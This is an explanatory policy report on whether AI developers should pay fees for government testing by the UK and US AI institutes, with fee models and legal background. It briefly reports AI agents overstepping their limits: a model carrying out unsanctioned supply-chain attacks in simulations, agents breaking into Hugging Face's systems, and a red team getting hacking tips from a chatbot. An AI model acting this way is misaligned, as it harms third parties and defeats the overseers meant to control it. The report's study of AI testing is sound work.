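# Charging AI developers for government testing: how fees affect what is tested, how often, and what is reported

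## What public AI evaluators do and who pays them

A public AI evaluator is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a chemical weapon. The models come from frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Taxpayers fund most of this testing. Some laws and proposals would make developers pay instead, through a charge for each test or a regular levy on all developers. Regulators in other industries have long charged the firms they oversee, and the design of a fee can affect what a regulator examines, how quickly it works and how much it tells the public.

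Britain and the United States announced the first two public evaluators in November 2023, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). Both were originally called the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two main reasons for a state body to do this work: developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and tests related to national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments can access. These reasons support state-run testing but don't settle who should pay for it.

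The British body became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and a technical staff of more than 100. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under the second Trump administration and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The center's agreements with developers predate that order and use the name CAISI.

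CAISI is a small research unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It formally reports to NIST's director, though Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

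### From access agreement to report

A pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its public release, starts with a voluntary agreement because neither AISI nor CAISI can order a company to hand over a model. CAISI has agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a Commerce Department spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under updated terms. The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements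 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

A company can agree to pre-release testing in principle and still withhold its model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reports that three of the four major developers failed to give the British institute, in its early period, the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. Relations seem to have improved a good deal since then, but access still depends on the developer's consent.

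A second American route runs through the national security agencies. An executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, set up a classified assessment of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross a secret threshold, and the government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected "trusted partners". This route is also voluntary. Outsiders know little about how federal testing will work in future. The White House said in August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a start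 date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished some weeks later.

Once there is an agreement, the developer decides which version of the model to supply. Commercial models have safeguards, the training and filters that make them refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator learns little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, so developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. AISI also tests the safeguards themselves, which requires a version with them in place and an explanation of how they work. AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards for this purpose. The tested version may therefore be one that no customer can buy. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’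 during cyber testing* notes this about two models that AISI tested in summer 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A good evaluation requires the developer's engineers to prepare a special version of the model and explain it to the evaluator. A fee pays for the evaluator's work, but it doesn't by itself oblige the developer to provide this help.

The AI Security Institute's first published testing exercise, in 2024, covered cyberattack, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and autonomous systems (models that act on their own over many steps). CAISI's remit emphasizes what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors.

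Some of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it had built with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it had a possible harmful use. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that such a test is trustworthy only if the models have never seen the questions, which is a reason for governments to keep their own tests.

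Other tests use a red team, a group of people who attack a system to find its weak points. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, the team's leader told The New York Times for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Benchmarks and red teams probably have quite different costs. Once someone has built a benchmark, running it on the next model takes mostly computing power, whereas a red team needs skilled people's time for every new model.

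The hardest area to test is loss of human control. This means testing whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, will do things nobody asked it to do. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will later install. The examples in CAISI's remit do not include loss of control, but in autumn 2026 CAISI helped write federal guidance on incidents in which agents act outside their instructions.

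There is no standard method for this work yet. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether it booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake along the way. An evaluator has to read the whole record of the agent's steps, which takes longer.

The results go first to people who can act on them privately. AISI's red team tells the company what it found, and the company tries to fix the problem and reports back. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also lists national security partners and foreign counterparts as recipients. CAISI writes reports, briefings and memos for US government readers, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. A task force of experts from several agencies can take part in the testing and comment on it.

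The public sees much less. TechUK (2024) reported that AISI planned from the start to publish only selected results and to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game them. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted 22 models that AISI had tested and described without naming, but only two detailed evaluations that it had published. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report used two years of tests to describe the field as a whole. AISI does sometimes publish findings that could embarrass a developer, such as the Astra finding, which names both the model and the fault. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI, by contrast, had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

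Neither AISI nor CAISI can block a release, so a developer may release a model even after a bad result. Araujo and colleagues list the absence of regulatory powers among the defining features of the British, American and Japanese institutes. AISI also doesn't certify models as safe or unsafe, and techUK describes AISI's evaluations as early warnings. A bad result can still alarm a minister or persuade a company to delay.

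### Who can pay for a test

Several arrangements go by the name of independent testing, and they differ in who supplies the money and who can take it away.

Legislatures fund the evaluators AISI and CAISI from general taxation, through grants called appropriations that are usually made yearly. Politicians, not developers, have a direct say in the amount.

A fee-funded evaluator would also be a government body staffed by officials, but a law would allow or require it to recover some or all of its costs from the firms it tests. Payment would be compulsory, so a developer that disliked the results could not stop paying or pay a more lenient tester instead. The developer could still lobby over the size of the fee and what the evaluator promises in return.

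A private auditor that a developer hires is in a weaker position, because its client can replace it. This arrangement is spreading. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026 have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. OpenAI has separately signed agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they get access to material including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. That access may be very good, but OpenAI chose the evaluators, and the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit what such firms see or stop using them. The companies would have this power even if they paid the evaluators nothing.

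Developers also offer researchers free use of a model or credits to spend on computing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that what matters is whether the provider can withdraw the resource at its own discretion. The paper counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the grant runs, and credits from a developer or a cloud company as only partly so. By this test, a compulsory levy could leave an evaluator more independent than a gift would, even though a gift can look less compromising than a fee, because no single firm could withdraw the levy.

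The same test also raises doubts about the tax-funded bodies. Parliament and Congress pay the salaries at AISI and CAISI, but the institutes depend on developers' consent for access to models, and developers can withdraw it. Araujo and colleagues recorded a concern in 2024 that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality, even though the institutes did not charge developers.

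### What a fee could change

A fee can affect which capabilities and risks an evaluator tests. For instance, the evaluator might keep working on loss of control, where methods are immature and results come slowly, or settle for benchmarks it can run on demand. A fee can also affect how often the evaluator tests a model, whether it tests again after release, and how long testing takes. Finally, it can affect who gets the results, how much detail they contain, and whether they name the model.

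Fees are under discussion now because demand for testing has outgrown its funding. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers disclosed incidents of their own. The Associated Press concluded that the government's capacity to check AI systems had not kept pace with their capabilities. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

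AI developers have far more money than the evaluators, so charging them for testing is an obvious idea. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that industry would finance and a separate organisation would run. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that federally funded research centres carry out classified cyber tests, partly because they do not rely on funding from the developers.

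No government body is known to fund its testing of AI models with fees from their developers. Any claim about how fees would affect AI testing must therefore be inferred from other fields, chiefly medicines, nuclear power, workplace safety and banking. The inference is weakest where the regulator in the other field can withhold something the firm needs. A drug company pays its regulator in the hope of getting permission to sell a drug, whereas an AI developer that paid CAISI today would get a test report and could release its model without one.

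## What happens when testing depends on government budgets

Congress has kept CAISI's budget at $10 million for three years in a row, most recently for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The congressional statement on the spending bill, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI work at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

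CAISI's budget of about $15 million in 2026 included money from a loan. The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) says the loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating agencies' technology, which lent $10 million spread over 2025 and 2026. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund's managers began requiring repayment of at least half the money on new investments in February 2024, and have given priority to full repayment since May 2025. CAISI may therefore have to use part of a later budget to pay for tests it has already run. When a House committee debated a bill on CAISI in June 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed an amendment on loan reimbursement but withdrew it, according to the House Science Committee's record.

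The period covered by the loan ended in September 2026, when Congress had still passed no regular spending bill for 2027. A stopgap law runs until 11 December. It funds military construction, for example, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). If the same terms apply to CAISI, its funding has probably returned to about $10 million a year, just as demand for its work has grown.

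AISI has £66 million a year, almost six times CAISI's funding, and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two ratios are consistent if Transformer counted the loan and the Associated Press didn't, since six times $15 million with the loan is $90 million and eight times $10 million without it is $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of all government spending. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of a country's government.

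### What the work would cost

IFP's own estimate is much lower. It priced the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Secretary had given CAISI, allowing about $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads, and then adding computing, contractors and support staff. A fully equipped CAISI would cost at least $84 million a year, and a limited version would cost $26 million. The limited version would run core tests on new American and foreign models, for example for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it would have to neglect many of its other tasks. By IFP's estimate, the larger budget would pay for a wider set of tests, run more often.

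Most of the money would pay for people. Building tests and standards would take $24.6 million of the larger budget, while monitoring the field and running the tests would take $13.7 million. IFP assumes that a test can be used for many years before it needs a major update. This seems optimistic for AI agents, because the methods for testing them are still unsettled. If tests go out of date sooner, CAISI will have to pay to rebuild them more often. A fee for each test would also have to cover this work, although its cost hardly depends on how many models CAISI tests.

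The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost of an enlarged CAISI at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. The memo's plans include 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing facility secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign states. Some tests require the evaluator to hold a copy of the model's weights, the parameters that make it work, and anyone who stole them could run the model. The memo argues that CAISI could not hold weights at an acceptable risk without such a facility, a problem that more money for salaries would not solve.

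Both organisations want a larger CAISI, so neither estimate is neutral. But the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, gave a similar figure at a hearing in July 2026, saying that CAISI would eventually need something closer to $100 million a year.

His bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise only $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits the spending, so CAISI would get nothing until Congress also passed an appropriation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly what it does now, but a little more and a little better.

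Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100 million and then withdrew the amendment. FedScoop reports that he said nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer reports that a procedural rule prevents a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. Both explanations may be true. But the committee did add to CAISI's duties in the same session by approving an amendment requiring CAISI to assess trends in AI systems doing AI research by themselves. With more duties and a capped budget, CAISI would have to do some of them less thoroughly or not at all.

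A longer draft, the Great American AI Act, would give CAISI the full $100 million. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks this would cover the forecast costs with a generous margin for error. But the draft's CAISI provisions would expire after three years, and Cato objects that Congress would build a complicated system and then let most of it lapse soon afterwards. People deciding whether to leave a well-paid job for government might well have the same worry. Transformer wrote in summer 2026 that the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

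The administration's request for 2027 lies between these figures, at $27 million for CAISI, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's background paper for the July hearing. It would also fund 34 new AI posts at NIST. IFP notes that the administration drew up the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models with much stronger cyberattack abilities than earlier ones. Although it would expand CAISI, the request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, mostly by ending one-off projects and a programme for small manufacturers. House appropriators proposed $725 million for NIST's research outside such projects, $119 million less than in 2026, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

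All these sums are small for the companies. If the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI split IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. The strongest practical argument for a levy is that it could close the gap without waiting for Congress to appropriate the money each year.

The shortage also pushes CAISI towards industry donations. IFP supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and philanthropies could fund CAISI's work. The Federation of American Scientists suggests the same foundation as a fallback if appropriations fall short. A company could stop its donations after a report it disliked, which it could not do with a levy. An underfunded evaluator may end up taking developers' money even without fees, which weakens the case for opposing fees in order to keep that money out.

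### Who controls the director, the models and the reports

Much of what CAISI can test depends on its budget, but most of the centre's troubles in 2026 came from decisions by the administration rather than a lack of money.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. The Associated Press confirms that the director lost the job within days but gives no reason. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director. A fee would not have protected Burns, because the same officials could have dismissed him whoever paid his salary. It might even have made his position harder if Anthropic had been paying it, because his critics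 could have added that his former employer was funding his office.

The second intervention came in June, when, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Nobody has given a public reason. The Associated Press did not establish who had given the order, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about CAISI. In May, the Commerce Department had already removed the details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, also without explanation.

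A lack of money probably did not cause the halt. In April, the administration asked Congress for $5 million in 2027 for CAISI's "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". Two months later, CAISI could not publish the evaluations it already had. The purpose given in the same line of the request was "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". A government can therefore use its budget to steer what an evaluator studies, and separately decide what the public can read. Fee income without such a stated purpose might give CAISI more freedom to choose its subjects, but it would not give CAISI permission to publish.

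Developers who paid for tests would not necessarily press for publication either. A company has good reason to want a full and quick report for its own engineers, but much less reason to want its competitors and customers to read it. The public now learns some of what it knows about testing from the documents developers release with new models. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately, so this doesn't prove that its tests are worse, but readers of those documents can't learn what it found.

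CAISI's evaluations also seem to have had little effect on what the government did. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend use of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals. According to Cato, the order was so complicated that the company cut off all customers. CAISI seems to have tested the model at issue only days earlier, and Transformer reports that CAISI's head at the time, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Yet the decision came out of a contest among senior officials, advisers and business leaders. Even if Anthropic had paid for the test, CAISI would have had no more influence unless a law had also required officials to consider the result.

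The order also matters for access, because developers now know that the US government can interrupt their sales at short notice. AISI depends on American companies for many of its most important tests. If the US government asked them to finish American testing before giving a model to AISI, AISI would have less time to test it before release. A British fee would not help, because the companies would still have more to lose by offending the US government than by making AISI wait. Only an agreement between the two governments, or a British law making early access a condition of selling in Britain, could settle which country tests first.

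In November the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an administration that values CAISI's advice may pay for more of it and also insist on keeping it private.

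### Financial and political independence

An evaluator is financially independent if nobody with a stake in its findings can cut its money because of them. It is politically independent if the politicians in office cannot choose its leaders, block its access to models or hold back its reports to suit themselves. When taxes fund the evaluator, the same government controls its money, leadership, access to models and reports, so it is easy to blame the funding for problems that come from the government's other powers.

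Britain helps to separate the effect of tax funding from that of the administration. AISI is also tax-funded and close to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. But AISI has kept publishing findings that name models and their faults, and Transformer judges that it has more influence across government than CAISI does. If tax funding alone stopped publication, AISI would have stopped too. The comparison covers only two bodies, and AISI's position is easier in one respect, because the developers it criticises are mostly foreign. Still, it suggests that the American halt in publication had more to do with the administration than with the source of CAISI's budget.

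AISI's freedom may not last, since a future British government could do what the American one has done. Tax funding allows this in both countries, and so would a fee if ministers kept their other powers. A fee could even give the government a new power if officials set the charge for each developer, because an administration could then make a company it disliked pay more.

Fees might have helped CAISI indirectly, because companies that pay for an office have a reason to complain when it lacks a director or falls behind, and politicians may listen to them. OpenAI has already asked for more support for CAISI, though it pays no fees. But if companies did pay, the firms that CAISI tests would be its main defenders, and they would probably press harder for fast results than for public ones.

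A law would be the more direct remedy for political interference. Obernolte's bill would write CAISI and its duties into statute, which Transformer argues would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the center. An administration could still leave the director's post empty or withhold a report, unless the statute also fixed the director's term and set a deadline for publication. The bill also orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, possibly to become a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to a different department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and its officials could find a damaging test result unwelcome even if no developer had paid for the test.

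Congress could write a fee into the same law as these protections, and would then have to decide whether CAISI could spend the income without a yearly vote. If the vote were still required, developers would be paying for the tests, but CAISI's budget would remain as exposed to politics as it is now.

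## Ways of charging developers and what each rewards

According to *User Fee Programs* (Lietzan 2023), American agencies collected $571.6 billion in fiscal year 2022 from the people and firms they serve or regulate, more than three times the figure of twenty years earlier. Some of these fees pay for something the payer asked for, such as a passport. Others cover nearly the whole cost of supervising an industry. A charge for testing AI models would fall between these, since the developer agrees to the test but it mainly protects other people.

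### Arguments for and against charging

The usual argument for a fee is that a company that trains a model able to help with cyberattacks creates the risk and earns money from selling the model, so it seems unfair for taxpayers to pay for testing it. Members of Congress made a similar argument about broadcasters around 1970. They wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to recover all its costs from the industry "in view of the profits regulated by this agency", in the words of a report quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974).

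The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, took a similar position in 1987. According to Lietzan, it recommended treating a compulsory inspection as a benefit to the firm that pays for it if the inspection reduces the risks the firm imposes on others. This reasoning fits AI testing quite well, except that the testing is voluntary.

Fees can also grow with the industry, unlike CAISI's appropriation, which stayed flat. A fee tied to developers' revenue or to the number of models tested rises automatically, whereas Congress would have to keep updating a fixed sum written into law.

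Economists also argue that prices prevent waste. If people pay what it costs to provide one more unit of a service, those who value it less than that will do without. Lietzan points out that the argument doesn't work for regular payments that fund regulation in general, and works poorly where a firm has to use the service. Meat processors can't skip federal inspection, for example, so a fee would hardly change how much of it they use.

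Because AI developers can skip government testing, a fee might lead some of them to decline it, and the public would lose most of the benefit. I expect a fee would matter little to the richest companies, for which a few million dollars is a small part of the cost of a new model. It could matter a lot to a small company, or to one that expects an embarrassing result and would welcome an excuse to decline.

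The main objection to fees is that an evaluator could come to depend on the companies it tests. Tax-funded agencies can be captured too, meaning that their decisions come to favour the industry, but fees give an agency another reason to worry about what the companies that pay think. Fees can also reduce public trust in the agency, even if its findings are sound. Another objection is that an agency that can raise money from industry may drift into programmes that suit the industry and receive little scrutiny, whereas one that wants a larger appropriation has to persuade a legislature.

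Fees can also keep small firms out. An AI start-up that gives away an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, might have almost no revenue to pay them with. Companies that wanted to build small nuclear reactors told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the annual fee for large reactors would make theirs uneconomic, and the NRC created a different fee structure for them. If fees fund the whole agency, other payers must cover any discount for small firms, plus the staff time spent deciding who qualifies.

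Finally, some work benefits the public so broadly that no firm should have to pay for it. Congress forbids the Coast Guard to charge for search and rescue. A classified briefing on what all current models could do for a terrorist is similar, because it serves the government and the public, and no developer ordered it.

### Per-test charges, levies and two-part fees

A per-test charge is a fee due each time the evaluator tests a model. If the charge is *p* and the evaluator runs *n* tests in a year, then:

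income = *p* × *n*

An agency can also charge by the hour, so its income equals the hourly rate multiplied by the hours billed. The NRC bills for much of its work this way.

A levy is a compulsory periodic payment by all covered firms, whether or not the evaluator tests their models. New York's law on frontier AI provides for one. If the levy raises a total of *L*, and each firm's share of it is *s*, with all the shares adding up to 1, then:

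each firm's payment = *s* × *L*

income = *L*

A two-part fee combines a levy of *A* with a smaller charge of *q* for each test:

each firm's payment = *s* × *A* + *q* × (number of tests of its models)

income = *A* + *q* × *n*

The effect of each fee depends on the evaluator's costs. Some costs are fixed for the year, such as permanent staff, secure computers and the work of designing tests. Others arise only when the evaluator runs another test. If fixed costs are *F* and each test adds *c*, total costs are *F* + *c* × *n*. An evaluator that expects to run *N* tests and wants to break even with a per-test charge must set it at:

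*p* = *c* + *F* / *N*

A hypothetical evaluator has fixed costs of $60 million, spends another $1 million on each test, and expects to run 20 tests. To break even on a per-test fee, it would have to charge $4 million, which covers the $1 million spent on the test and a $3 million share of the fixed costs. A levy would have to raise $80 million to cover the same costs. A two-part fee could raise the fixed $60 million through a levy and charge $1 million for each test. The table shows the evaluator's surplus or deficit under each fee.

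| Tests in the year | Total costs | $4m per-test charge | $80m levy | Two-part fee: $60m levy plus $1m per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $70m | −$30m | +$10m | $0 |
| 20 | $80m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 21 | $81m | +$3m | −$1m | $0 |

Under the per-test charge, an extra test brings in $4 million and costs $1 million, so the evaluator has a strong financial reason to run more tests and to choose the kind it can repeat quickly. If developers order only 10 tests, it loses $30 million because it still has to pay its staff. A year with few new models could force it to dismiss staff it will need the next year.

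The levy has the opposite effect. An extra test costs the evaluator $1 million and earns it nothing, so it can save money by testing less. But it can also spend a year on a difficult problem without losing income, or test a model whose developer never asked for it, though the levy doesn't ensure that it will do either.

Under the two-part fee, the evaluator breaks even however many tests it runs, so it has no financial reason to prefer more tests or fewer. This holds only if the charge per test matches what the test costs. If a test costs $2 million and the charge is $1 million, the evaluator loses money on each one. If the charge is $3 million, it has a reason to look for more customers.

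The type of fee also affects which tests developers ask for. Suppose a developer thinks a second test of its model, after some late changes, is worth $2 million. It will decline if the fee is $4 million, even though the test would cost the evaluator only $1 million. It will accept under the two-part fee. Under a pure levy, the second test is free to the developer, which may then ask for tests of trivial updates and use the evaluator for routine quality control.

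Hourly billing rewards long tests if the rate is above the evaluator's costs, whereas a fixed charge favours short tests because it brings in the same money however long the test takes. Billing by the hour could therefore help with the slow work of testing AI agents, but it also gives developers a reason to dispute the hours.

Governments sometimes set fees to influence the payer's behaviour. An AI evaluator might, for example, offer a discount to developers that hand over their models early. But a difference in fees has little effect if the payer can pass it on to someone else. The US Environmental Protection Agency charged different fees for paper and electronic records of hazardous waste to encourage companies to switch to electronic records. According to Lietzan, the waste facilities passed the fee on to the companies shipping the waste, and so had little reason to invest in switching.

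### Dividing a levy

A levy also needs a rule for dividing the total. Suppose five invented firms, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, have combined revenue of $100 billion and must pay the $80 million between them. Alder, the largest, then stops developing frontier models and leaves the scheme. In the last two columns, the remaining firms must still pay the full amount.

| Firm | Revenue | Equal split | Split by revenue | Equal split without Alder | Split by revenue without Alder |
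|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $50bn | $16m | $40m | none | none |
| Birch | $25bn | $16m | $20m | $20m | $40m |
| Cedar | $15bn | $16m | $12m | $20m | $24m |
| Dogwood | $8bn | $16m | $6.4m | $20m | $12.8m |
| Elm | $2bn | $16m | $1.6m | $20m | $3.2m |

An equal split takes 0.8% of Elm's revenue and only 0.032% of Alder's. A split by revenue takes 0.08% from each company, which seems fairer, but half of the evaluator's income then comes from Alder alone. When Alder leaves, the other four must pay twice as much, even though their own models haven't changed.

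The law could instead fix each firm's rate, so that the other firms would not pay more. The evaluator would then lose $40 million a year under the split by revenue, or $16 million under the equal split. It would save $1 million for each test of an Alder model it no longer ran, but these savings would fall far short of $40 million. If the law let the evaluator keep past surpluses in reserve, they could give it time to adjust.

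### How payers gain influence without buying a result

Alder can influence the evaluator without asking for a kinder report, by mentioning that it is thinking of moving its research abroad or by lobbying for a higher threshold that would exempt it. The evaluator's managers can see that losing Alder's fees would mean losing half their budget. Under a per-test charge the risk is more immediate, since a developer that dislikes its report can order fewer tests next year. In the example, each lost order costs the evaluator $3 million, after subtracting what it saves by not running the test.

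Budget negotiations give payers another way to influence the agency. An agency that can recover whatever it spends has little reason to economise, so payers can fairly ask to see the accounts. The NRC publishes the spreadsheets behind its fees. But a developer that is allowed to question the cost of a research programme can also question whether the programme should exist. The agency is under the most pressure when its fee law is about to expire and it would have to dismiss staff without a renewal. Congress must renew the US drug-review fee every five years, for instance, and critics argue that this gives the industry leverage, although Lietzan notes that some renewals have included terms the industry strongly opposed.

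Fees may bias an agency's decisions even if no payer exerts pressure. The US Patent and Trademark Office earns much of its income from fees it can collect only after it grants a patent. Frakes and Wasserman, whose 2013 study Lietzan describes, found that this schedule biased the office towards granting patents. The bias was stronger for technologies whose owners tend to renew their patents, for large applicants, and when the office seemed short of money. An AI evaluator grants nothing, so its results wouldn't affect its income so directly. The study is still good evidence that a fee schedule can affect a whole institution's decisions without any deal between an official and a company.

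A theory of pay helps to explain how this could affect the choice of tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who has several duties, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In a simple version the worker puts effort *t*₁ into a task whose output the employer can count, and *t*₂ into one whose output nobody can count. The employer pays:

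wage = *b* + *a* × (measured output of the first task)

Here *b* is fixed pay and *a* is the bonus rate. Suppose an hour of work is equally tiring on either task, so the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, *t*₁ + *t*₂. Only time spent on the first task raises the wage, so any bonus above zero pulls effort away from the second. If the second task matters enough, the employer does best to set *a* at zero and pay a fixed wage, even though the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. This assumes the worker will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

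Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate the problem with the example of teachers' pay. Critics of bonuses tied to pupils' test scores argued that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A per-test charge would reward an AI evaluator much as such a bonus rewards a teacher, whereas a levy is closer to a fixed wage. Completed tests are easy to count and bill, but progress on methods for testing loss of human control is much harder to measure. Even under a levy, a promise to finish most tests by a deadline could have a similar effect to a per-test charge, because managers would have a target for only some of the work.

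The model also accounts for the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. For a single measured task, it subtracts ½ × *r* × *a*² × *σ*² from the combined gains of employer and worker, where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and *σ*² is the variance of the error in measuring output. Raising the bonus therefore increases the amount subtracted by more when luck plays a greater part in the result. An evaluator faces a similar problem because the number of tests depends partly on when companies finish their models. A public body that can't easily borrow would have good reason to fear the $30 million deficit in the example.

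One remedy in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is to give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. An evaluator could likewise have one team run billable tests while a separately funded team worked on new methods. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat restrictions as a substitute for bonuses, so a law might reserve a share of staff time for research that no developer had ordered.

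The comparison has limits because civil servants don't take home the surplus from a test. A fee would affect them mainly through budgets, hiring and what their managers praise. An agency can reduce this effect further by keeping the people who do the tests out of decisions about fees. Lietzan reports that the patent office and the Food and Drug Administration already do this. But Frakes and Wasserman still found a bias at the patent office, so this safeguard is probably not enough by itself.

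### What American law allows

A US agency can charge for some services without a new law. The Independent Offices Appropriation Act, 1952, says that services to particular people or companies should pay for themselves as far as possible, and it allows agency heads to set fair charges by regulation. NIST could presumably use the Act to charge for CAISI's tests, but it could not use the Act to impose a levy, because of two Supreme Court decisions from March 1974.

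In the cable television case, the FCC estimated that supervising the industry cost it $1,145,400 a year and charged every cable system 30 cents per subscriber, which would bring in almost exactly that amount. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency could not simply add up its costs and design a formula to recover them. The Court reasoned that some of the spending must have benefited the public, "unless the entire regulatory scheme is a failure". The Act allowed a charge only for the value the payer received.

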